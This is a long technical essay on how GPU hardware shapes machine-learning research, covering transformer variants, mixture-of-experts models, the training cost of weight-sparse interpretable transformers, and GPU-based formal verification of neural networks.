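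Both chips specialise in dense matrix multiplication, so much of this gap must come from software. Timing one small function at a time probably exaggerates the slowdown, because fixed start-up time makes up more of the total than it would in a real program. The software versions also date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures may be out of date. Still, someone with an unusual idea that relied on sorting would have had good reason to stay on the GPU.

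### Ideas that lost without a handicap

Fit to the hardware doesn't decide everything, because ideas that fit well often fail. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in one codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct.

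Their results also allow a rough test of the hardware lottery. Fedus and colleagues trained each variant for the same number of steps, however long that took, so a slow method got as much training as a fast one. The baseline ran at 3.50 steps per second, and six variants ran at fewer than 3:

| Variant | Steps per second | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 3.50 | 1.838 |
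| Fixup | 2.95 | 2.067 |
| Dynamic convolution | 2.65 | 2.047 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 2.24 | 1.821 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.88 | 2.053 |
| Weighted Transformer | 0.59 | 1.989 |
| Product key memory | 0.25 | 1.798 |

Four of the six were both slower and worse than the baseline, so a faster chip would not have made them competitive in this test. Product key memory is the more relevant case for the hardware lottery. It gives the network a large table of stored vectors and looks up only the few that best match each token. It reached a lower loss than the baseline but ran at a fourteenth of the speed. In principle it needs only slightly more arithmetic, and Fedus and colleagues blame the slowdown on an inefficient implementation in their framework, Mesh TensorFlow. It also had almost twice as many weights as the baseline, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

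The study also gives Hooker some support. Several of the larger changes that helped, including mixture-of-experts models, were developed in Mesh TensorFlow, the same codebase the study used to test them. Perhaps those ideas were better, or perhaps they benefited from being tested where they were developed. Fedus and colleagues conclude that improvements may depend heavily on implementation details.

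Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to models of 1.2 billion weights, comparing average scores over 12 language tests. Every variant was trained on the same text, and the amount of arithmetic it needed was within 0.13% of the baseline's. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two changes helped, five hurt and the other twelve made no clear difference. The best, a variant of softmax called Softpick, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%. With the other change that helped, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

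At that larger size, all seven of the promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unusually poor run would make all seven changes look better than they are.

Zhao and colleagues left out designs that replace the transformer's core, such as state-space models, so they didn't test the ideas that fit the hardware worst. But their results give a base rate for how often ideas help when hardware is no obstacle. If only two of 19 clearly do, then most ideas that ran badly and failed would probably have failed anyway, unless badly fitting ideas are unusually good.

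Software affected even this test. One of the changes that hurt results, HyperConnections, widens the paths that carry information between layers. The shared code could implement only part of that design, so Zhao and colleagues tested a reduced version. They also used the same training recipe throughout, one meant for ordinary transformers.

### When the field pays for the software

Mixture-of-experts models are the best evidence that an architecture can succeed despite fitting the hardware poorly. They replace the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This lets developers add weights without adding much arithmetic per token. But the work becomes irregular because some experts receive many tokens and others few. When the experts are on different chips, the program also has to send tokens back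 and forth between them.

In tests by Fedus and colleagues, one such model, the Switch Transformer, had five times as many weights as the baseline and reached a final loss of 1.758, well below the baseline's 1.838. It ran only 9% slower, on a framework whose developers had such models in mind. Others later wrote more software for these models. MegaBlocks, a set of kernels that Trevor Gale and colleagues released in 2022, handles unequal groups of tokens without padding the groups or dropping tokens. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepEP, a library for exchanging tokens between GPUs.

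This investment was easier to justify than one in capsules for two reasons. Each expert is still a pair of dense matrix products, so tensor cores can handle most of the computation and only the traffic between experts is irregular. The benefit was also visible early, in a product that companies already wanted to sell, whereas capsules needed new kernels before anyone could find out whether they had a benefit.

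Hardware still affects which mixture-of-experts design works best. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), at Amazon, asked how sparse these models should be, where sparsity is the share of weights that a model leaves unused for a given token. When they counted only arithmetic, sparser models were always better, up to 98.5%, the highest sparsity they examined. They then limited training to five days on four servers of B200 GPUs. Under that limit, the sparsest designs used the chips so inefficiently that they processed much less text. The best design was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the 98.5% design. They also trained models of up to 250 billion weights and found that the ranking flipped, as predicted, when they counted hardware time instead of arithmetic.

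### Is using the hardware well a merit?

Someone who rejects the hardware lottery argument can accept all this and still deny that luck was involved. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton points to fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition, where general methods that exploited computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. If he is right, an idea is good partly because it can turn the available computation into results. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) present this case charitably in *All in on MatMul?*, a post on Computer Architecture Today, before they answer it. On this view, when everyone improves the same platform, the gains compound and ideas compete on more equal terms. The lottery gives way to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, which is work within a shared framework. In *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), Yazdanbakhsh grants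 part of this, writing that the lottery can speed up progress by concentrating effort on what is immediately tractable.

They answer that a shared platform can hide what it excludes, because if everyone owns the same chips, nobody sees the results that other chips would have produced. The field then notices the loss only when it badly needs an alternative. According to Hooker, the exclusion might persist because a chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years, so designers build for models already known to work.

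This answer shows little more than that a better algorithm could exist. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that the brain relies on sparse, event-driven signals, and that doubling the computation spent on matrix multiplication lowers a model's loss by only about 5%, but neither fact shows that such an algorithm does exist.

But Sutton's argument also has a gap, because it concerns the amount of computation and not the kind. A method confined to a GPU's slower ordinary cores will seem to scale badly, and some of that would disappear on a different chip. Whether the method or the chip causes the poor scaling makes no practical difference to a company that has to train a model this year, since it can only use chips that someone sells, but it is the main question for a funder deciding which ideas deserve another ten years of support.

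### Evidence in place of the missing comparison

Hooker concedes that it is hard to model how this world compares with one that had different chips. No experiment can make that comparison directly, but some come close.

The easiest test is to compare ideas after equal training, ignoring how long it took, as Fedus and colleagues did. If an idea still does worse, speed alone can't fix it. An idea that does better but runs slowly, like product key memory, may be a real case of the hardware lottery and is worth an engineer's time. The comparison should include task scores as well as loss. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing softmax with the simpler sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average test score by 16 percentage points.

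Writing a good kernel for an idea also tests whether poor hardware fit was holding it back. If researchers still ignore the idea, poor fit was at most part of the reason. A 2018 course project made capsules 2.2 times faster and they didn't take over, but this is a weak test because engineers have given convolution far more attention. Mixture-of-experts models got far more help than capsules and spread widely. Running the same method on chips with different strengths, as Ternovtsii and Bilak did, shows directly how much its ranking depends on the chip.

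None of this helps with an idea whose advantage appears only at a scale too large for anyone to try. Deep plain neural networks were in that position until Cireşan and colleagues trained large ones on a GPU.

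## Why do sparse networks that are easier to interpret cost so much to train?

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network produces its answers. One approach is to train a weight-sparse transformer, in which almost every weight is zero, but at scale this may need more computation than anyone can afford. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small networks of this kind and traced some of their mechanisms down to single connections. They estimate that such a network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as an ordinary one of similar ability.

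### Superposition

A single neuron in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things, so an observer can learn little from its activation. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features, or concepts, than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern across several neurons.

Two neurons can represent three features in this way. The features can have the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the two neurons' activations with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, their readings are each ½ instead of 1. The network therefore makes errors when features coincide, but it can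 represent a third feature, which is a worthwhile trade if features rarely coincide. The first neuron responds to all three features.

On this view, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network in which the features don't overlap. Gao and colleagues tried to train a network closer to that larger one directly. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections to write it and read it back, so limiting the connections favors keeping each feature in one place. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in a layer with 4,096 inputs, each output depends on about four inputs, few enough for a person to check the connections by hand.

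Mixture-of-experts models are also called sparse, but the weights inside each expert are almost all nonzero, so they don't have this property.

### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained a transformer much like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Python code written by other OpenAI models. It typically had eight layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. After each training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

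To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. The program deleted a neuron or channel (one position in a vector) by fixing its activation at its average over the training data. The remaining part is the circuit for that task, and its size is the number of nonzero weights it contains. At equal task loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code.

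One of the simplest circuits closes a string. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit works in two steps:

1. Near the start of the network, two neurons read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
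2. Later, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type neuron as its value. The query at the last token is nearly constant, so the attention scores depend on the keys, and most of the attention goes to the opening mark. The head copies that mark's value to the last token. A positive value raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative value that of a single one.

The whole circuit has nine connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the network in total, so a researcher could plausibly find the mechanism without knowing the task in advance. That would be harder for a circuit that counts nested brackets, where the main channels have 283 connections and components left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on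 each.

### How sparse is sparse enough?

GPUs can't easily save computation by skipping the zeros in a sparse network, because the zeros are scattered and tensor cores work on solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues explain this problem in an appendix. A fast kernel copies large rectangular tiles of a matrix from main memory to the chip and sends them to the tensor cores in a steady stream. If the program keeps only the nonzero weights, it has to fetch individual numbers from irregular positions, which interrupts the stream and reduces data reuse. The program must then either multiply all the zeros on the tensor cores or skip them on the slower ordinary cores.

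The break-even point is easy to calculate. Suppose a dense product takes F operations, the tensor cores perform T operations per second, the ordinary cores perform C, and a share d of the weights is nonzero. The dense method takes F/T seconds and the sparse one dF/C, so they take equally long when

d = C/T.

Gao and colleagues put T at about 989 trillion and C at about 60 trillion for the H100, so the break-even point is about 6%. NVIDIA's figures for the B200 are 2,250 trillion and 75 trillion, which lower the break-even point to 3.3%. A matrix therefore has to be about twice as sparse on the newer chip before skipping the zeros saves time.

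These figures assume that both kinds of core reach their peak speed. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. In their sparsest models, 0.1% of the weights are nonzero, which is well below even that threshold.

Memory traffic then limits the speed-up. In the 4,096-by-4,096 example, the tensor cores of a B200 need about 61 microseconds to process 4,096 tokens with the dense matrix. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the ordinary cores have just 137 million operations to do, which takes less than 2 microseconds. But the chip must still read every input activation and write every output, about 67 million bytes, which takes at least 8.4 microseconds. The speed-up is therefore at most about sevenfold, although the arithmetic alone would allow 33-fold. The program could loosen this limit by also skipping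 activations that are zero.

### Where the extra cost comes from

Training the 10-billion-weight model takes one B200 about ten months, so with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute it would take 85 to 850 years. A company with 1,000 of these chips could still finish in one to ten months, if the ratio held for a model of that size. That might be acceptable for a single research model, but hardly for a product that also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to run.

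Gao and colleagues don't report how much compute each cause adds, but their description allows a rough estimate. The largest cause is probably multiplication by zero weights. Their training program used dense kernels, which at the highest sparsity perform 1,000 multiplications for every one that uses a nonzero weight. If a sparse network were as capable as a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights, this waste alone would make it take 1,000 times as much compute to train.

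Part of this waste comes from software rather than the chip. Gao and colleagues had ideas for faster kernels and had tested some of them. For instance, PyTorch finds the largest entries by sorting, and they found that searching for a cut-off value was much faster. But their training method wasn't suited to using these kernels, and they chose not to rebuild the code because that would have made it harder to try new ideas quickly. An independent reimplementation of their method trained about three times as fast in its author's tests.

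Better sparse kernels would not be enough, because only two of the three matrix products in training, XW and GWᵀ, involve the sparse weight matrix. The third, XᵀG, multiplies activations by gradients, which are not sparse in the same way. Training can't simply skip the entries of this product for weights that are now zero, because those entries are needed to determine which of those weights should become nonzero.

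On the B200, three dense products take about 183 microseconds. If the first two took 8.4 microseconds each, the total would be about 78, so training would be only 2.3 times as fast. Even a chip that skipped zeros with no overhead could not make these three products more than three times as fast while the third stayed dense. That limit comes from the training algorithm. Gao and colleagues suggest estimating which weights should become nonzero, or checking only occasionally, as earlier work on sparse training has done.

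Other parts of the algorithm stay dense too. The optimiser, AdamW, which turns gradients into weight changes, keeps two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. When Gao and colleagues discarded most of these averages, training got noticeably worse. Starting dense and removing weights gradually also adds compute, and the largest and sparsest models did better when this phase took up 80% of training instead of half. This extra compute may be avoidable, because some much faster schedules ended with a similar loss.

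Training also wasted computation on the many neurons that died, meaning that they stopped contributing anything. These neurons would be just as useless on another chip. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping at least four nonzero weights on each neuron.

Finally, sparsity can reduce capability. Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made circuits smaller but predictions worse. When they made the network wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it became sparser, its circuits got smaller and its predictions improved. A wider network has more places to put the same number of connections, so each connection can be more useful.

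Sparsity doesn't always waste arithmetic. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) studied language models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. At the best level of sparsity for a given amount of computation, sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. But fewer operations don't always take less time. If the zeros are scattered, moving the work to an H100's ordinary cores, which are about 15 times slower than its tensor cores, would more than cancel the saving. That is close to a pure hardware lottery, because the sparse method needs less arithmetic but would run more slowly on the chip. The networks in that study were sparse for the sake of accuracy, though, which may call for far more nonzero weights than interpretability does.

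Cheaper computation would not solve the problem of keeping larger sparse networks interpretable. Gao and colleagues had difficulty doing this beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes both this and the cost as challenges.

### Is the limit fundamental?

Gao and colleagues argue that sparse networks can never match dense ones in kernel efficiency, even on a chip built for them. Such a chip would have to route each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic unit. The wiring for this takes up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic units, so the dense chip will always perform more multiplications per unit of area.

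Regular patterns of zeros avoid most of this wiring. In 2:4 sparsity, the pattern behind NVIDIA's doubled advertised speeds, at least two of every four neighbouring entries are zero. Gao and colleagues tried this and got a speedup of less than a factor of two. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) tests a related pattern on NVIDIA's B200 GPU, in which four of every eight entries are zero. The sparse kernel was up to 1.65 times as fast as its dense counterpart, but a complete serving system processed only 1.18 times as much text in the same time. With both sparsity and lower numerical precision, a model with a trillion weights kept 96.09% of its original accuracy, compared with 99.36% with lower precision alone.

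Hardware that skips two of every four weights helps interpretability very little, because a network with half its weights is still far too dense to trace. A network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 could use the same hardware with almost no changes, since groups of four with more than two nonzero weights would hardly ever occur if the weights were scattered at random. But the chip would still process 500 entries for each nonzero one.

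The kernels that Sakana AI and NVIDIA published in March 2026 look like a more direct challenge, because they use irregular zeros in training as well as in finished models (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*). However, these zeros are in the activations, and the weight matrices stay dense. Cetin and colleagues used ReLU and penalized large activations, which left more than 99% of the activations in the middle of each feed-forward block at zero, with almost no loss of accuracy.

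Feed-forward layers in recent transformers have three weight matrices. The first, the gate, determines which neurons are active for a token. Cetin and colleagues compute the gate's output for every neuron on the tensor cores, and the same kernel packs the nonzero results together before writing them to memory. A second kernel then reads one whole column of the second matrix and one whole row of the third for each active neuron. The pattern of active neurons is irregular, but reading each neuron's weights together suits the GPU much better than fetching weights one at a time.

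Cetin and colleagues' sparse model with 2 billion weights processed text 20.5% faster than its dense counterpart and trained 21.9% faster. Their smallest sparse model, with half a billion weights, trained 1.5% slower than its dense counterpart. These gains are modest for skipping 99% of the neurons, largely because the gate and the attention layers remain dense. If feed-forward parts account for 80% of the arithmetic, as they say is the case in larger models, eliminating two of the three matrix products in those parts would only about double the speed.

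Sparse activations are also a poor substitute for sparse weights when the aim is interpretability. In tests by Gao and colleagues, some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

Neither result refutes the argument about wiring. But that argument shows only that sparse networks incur some penalty for each useful multiplication, so it is fair to call the existence of a gap "fundamental" but not its present size of 100 to 1,000 times. If a nonzero weight is worth as much in a sparse network as in a dense one, and a kernel ran the ordinary cores at full speed, the arithmetic penalty would be a factor of about 15 on an H100 and 30 on a B200. A chip with less of its area devoted to tensor cores could have a smaller penalty. Gao and colleagues give no estimate for a purpose-built chip, and in the same appendix they call the software and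 optimisation problems tractable.

### Do the circuits show what the network does?

Whether it is worth closing the gap in training cost depends on how much we can learn from sparse networks' circuits. Gao and colleagues found that each circuit can still do its task when the rest of the network is frozen at average values, and that the full network does badly when only the circuit is frozen.

A replication on short English stories casts doubt on the pruning step, because deleting the right parts of a large network can evidently create an ability as well as reveal one. The replication did find smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But pruning also found circuits for behaviour that made no sense. In one test, the task was to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 neurons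 and channels that did this more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten.

Another test used sentences with two people, in which the correct pronoun refers to the first. During pruning, the two people were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. When both people were of the same sex, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet pruning often left circuits that used only the second method, and these gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero in same-sex sentences.

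These tests mostly replaced deleted activations with zero instead of their average, which produced smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits than the original method would have. Their results are evidence against the pruning program, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

The bracket-counting circuit gives better evidence that at least some circuits are real. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that is how the network works, a long list should dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues tried long lists on the unpruned network, and it failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about the whole network is much less likely to happen by accident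 than a low loss after pruning.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. They then restored the weight only in the places that matched the program. If the program was right, this recovered most of the lost accuracy, while restoring the weight only in the other places recovered little. A weight counted as robustly interpretable if its program reliably passed this test on text the language model hadn't been given.

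By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in the sparse model by Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. (The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.) Sparse training therefore makes a much larger share of weights interpretable, and this result doesn't depend on the disputed pruning method. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no description that held up, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what it does.

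### Explaining dense models instead

In a 2025 Alignment Forum post of the same title, Gao describes the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Such a model might reveal mechanisms that dense models share. He has never proposed sparse training for the most capable models. Several groups have looked for ways to apply the same idea directly to dense models with less compute.

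Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and linked them with bridges, which translate activations from each model to the other at every layer. This let them change one channel in the sparse model and carry the change over to the dense one. When they altered the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, involving colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. Bridges still require a sparse model, so they don't remove the need for extra training compute, but Gao and colleagues suggest reducing it by covering only a narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception.

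Another option is to start from a trained model and make only part of it sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this by training the model further to make its attention sparse. In GPT-2, the important attention connections before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent. The paper treats this reorganisation as the purpose of the method. It is a drawback for someone who needs to check the original model, because the simpler mechanism may not be the one the original used.

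*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) leaves the dense model as it is and approximates its weight matrices, replacing a matrix W with a product AB in which both A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can test and delete units one at a time. At equal accuracy, the method used less than 1% of the data that competing methods needed to train their replacements, and it generally produced circuits with fewer connections.

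This approach fits existing hardware and software far better than training a sparse network does. It starts from a model that anyone can download, and the analysis is small enough that slow sparse arithmetic hardly matters. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights, but they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest version of GPT-2, which required some retraining. They measured the number of connections and the effect of deleting units, but a person may still be unable to say what a unit with few connections means. Even so, a rough account of a model that people use may be more valuable for safety than a clear account of an unused one.

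### Did GPUs favour opaque models?

In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue more broadly that GPUs encouraged the field to build uninterpretable models. They start with models that people can read, such as decision trees, which test one feature at a time, and generalised additive models, which add up separate functions of each feature. Both are localised, meaning they avoid mixing many features together. Neural networks mix features at every layer, and training them requires moving huge numbers of gradients, which GPUs can do because of their very high memory bandwidth. Seet and colleagues argue that slower connections would have forced designers to build more localised models, with more complicated computation inside each node.

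History supports part of this. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues rejected methods including decision trees for the GPU because of their memory access. The break-even calculation also supports it, since removing 90% of a network's connections at random and skipping them gives no speed-up on a B200.

But Seet and colleagues report no experiments, and several steps in the argument are weak. They acknowledge that localised models can also run in parallel; the terms of an additive model, for example, are easy to compute at the same time. They also say that decision trees fall behind neural networks on images and language because each split can express so little, which would be true on any chip. Without GPUs, language models might have been weaker without being any easier to interpret.

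Their example of a capable machine with slow connections is the brain, which they admit is hard to interpret. They attribute this to the unfamiliar functions that biological neurons compute, not to locality. Yet their proposal also relies on more complicated nodes, so it could make the nodes hard to interpret instead of the connections. They would add a penalty for complicated interactions to prevent this, but designers can also apply such a penalty to networks trained on GPUs. Their one example from artificial networks, brain-inspired modular training, also got its locality from a penalty during training, not from the hardware.

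Superposition doesn't depend on GPUs either. Packing extra features into neurons helps a network whenever neurons are scarce, and slow connections could make this more useful, since each number sent would have to carry more information. Gao and colleagues found concepts spread across several neurons even when only one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The alternatives to GPUs that Seet and colleagues survey are mostly speculative. They consider analogue electronics the most mature, but not expressive enough to lead to more localised models than GPUs do. The option they rate highly for both efficiency and expressiveness is molecular machinery, which nobody can yet manufacture in practice. The evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that removing most of a network's connections, which is one route to interpretability, is much more expensive on GPUs than the arithmetic requires.

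## Can proofs about neural networks be computed efficiently on GPUs?

It is possible to prove something about a network's outputs without understanding its circuits. Formal verification means proving that every input in some region gives an output with a stated property. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task in terms of a network Φ, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs S. A verifier must show that

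Φ(x) ∉ S for every x in X.

For example, X might contain every image that differs from one photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and S might contain every output in which another label scores highest. Tests can find a violation but can't rule one out, because X contains infinitely many points. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

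An influential early verifier used an algorithm suited to CPUs. Its most successful successors run most of their computation as large matrix products on GPUs. Researchers have therefore managed to reformulate one safety method, verification, for GPUs, but nobody has yet done the same for weight-sparse training.

### Reluplex

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that steers drones away from other aircraft. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. 45 small networks could do the same job in under 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. It takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn.

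Each ReLU is either active and passes its input on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, which standard solvers can handle. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Reluplex tries to split on as few ReLUs as possible. It extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints, and proves a property by searching for an input that violates it:

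1. It starts with a value for every variable, even if some values break the linear constraints or don't match what a ReLU would output.
2. It repairs one broken constraint at a time. This often takes a pivot, which rewrites the table of equations so that a different variable can change.
3. As it goes, it works out tighter limits on the variables. A ReLU whose input must be positive is active, so it needs no split.
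4. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it tries the active and inactive cases separately.

If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation exists, so the property holds. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the limits to determine the rest.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions. Two of the solvers answered none within four hours, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. Realistic properties took much longer to check. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (the advice with the lowest score is best). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

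This algorithm is poorly suited to GPUs. Each pivot starts from the table the previous one produced, so pivots must run in sequence and most of a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units would be idle. A large network can need millions of pivots.

### Bounds in place of equations

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's values can't exceed for any input in the region. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how it works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

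y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The simplest version tracks an interval for each value. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, which gives an upper bound of 4 on y. The true maximum is 2. The first ReLU reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and the second only when x₂ is −1, but the intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x₂.

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps track of this by using lines instead of intervals. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at l and u:

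ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for the two ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the limit falls from 4 to 3. Splitting into cases closes the rest of the gap. If the first ReLU is inactive, it contributes nothing, so y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which settles that case. If the first ReLU is active, the limit is still 3, so the program splits on the second one as well. With both active, y = 2x₁, and with only the first active, y = x₁ + x₂, both of which are at most 2. These three cases prove the exact answer. This procedure is called branch and bound because it branches only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer.

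Lower limits leave more choice, because any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 never rises above the ReLU. In the example, slopes of 0 give y ≥ 0, which is exact, while slopes of 1 give only y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to improve the slopes step by step, much as training improves weights.

Each split also adds information that plain CROWN can't use. When both ReLUs are active, y = 2x₁, and the minimum over the whole square is −2. But this case contains only inputs for which x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least zero. Subtracting multiples of these two quantities can only lower the result, so for any β₁ and β₂ that are not negative,

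y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

Setting both multipliers to 1 makes the right-hand side zero, so y ≥ 0. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced this technique, which handles the constraints from splits without a slow linear-programming solver.

### Many cases in one product

For a deep network, CROWN starts from the output and works backward. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's values, replaces each ReLU with a line, and multiplies by the weight matrix to get a weighted sum of the values one layer earlier. Suppose each row of a matrix A holds the coefficients for one case of the search. Apart from some constants that the program adds up along the way, each layer takes the step

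A ← (A ∘ D)Wᵀ,

where D holds the slopes that each case uses for each ReLU. This is nearly the same computation as GWᵀ, the backward product in training.

All the cases share the same W, so the chip can reuse each weight across hundreds of cases, as it does across a batch of training examples. The arithmetic is also the same for every case. Irregular work suits GPUs badly, but the only irregular part of this tree search is choosing which cases go into the next batch.

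The method also benefits from existing software. Zhang's group built its verifier, α,β-CROWN, on its own open library for bound propagation, which runs on PyTorch and CUDA. PyTorch can compute the gradients for α and β automatically, and the library supports convolutional networks, transformers and many activation functions.

CROWN's bounds are looser than a linear-programming solver's because CROWN picks its lines by a fixed rule, whereas the solver searches for the tightest combination. A GPU verifier therefore usually has to examine more cases. Optimising α and β recovers some of the lost precision. For small networks, α,β-CROWN still combines its bounds with a conventional mixed-integer solver, which suggests that quickly computed bounds are not always the best choice even when a GPU is available.

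### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reported that Zhang's team had already won the competition four years in a row.

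| Problems | Weights in the network | Time limit per problem | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, full-size photographs | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

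On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 proofs of the "clear of conflict" property. On what appear to be the same problems, α,β-CROWN, using a GPU, typically took about two seconds, not counting start-up, which is roughly 5,000 times as fast. The verifier nnenum, running without a GPU, solved all 45 problems in 1 to 78 seconds, half of them in about five seconds or less. Most of the gain on these small networks must therefore have come from better algorithms and faster CPUs rather than the GPU.

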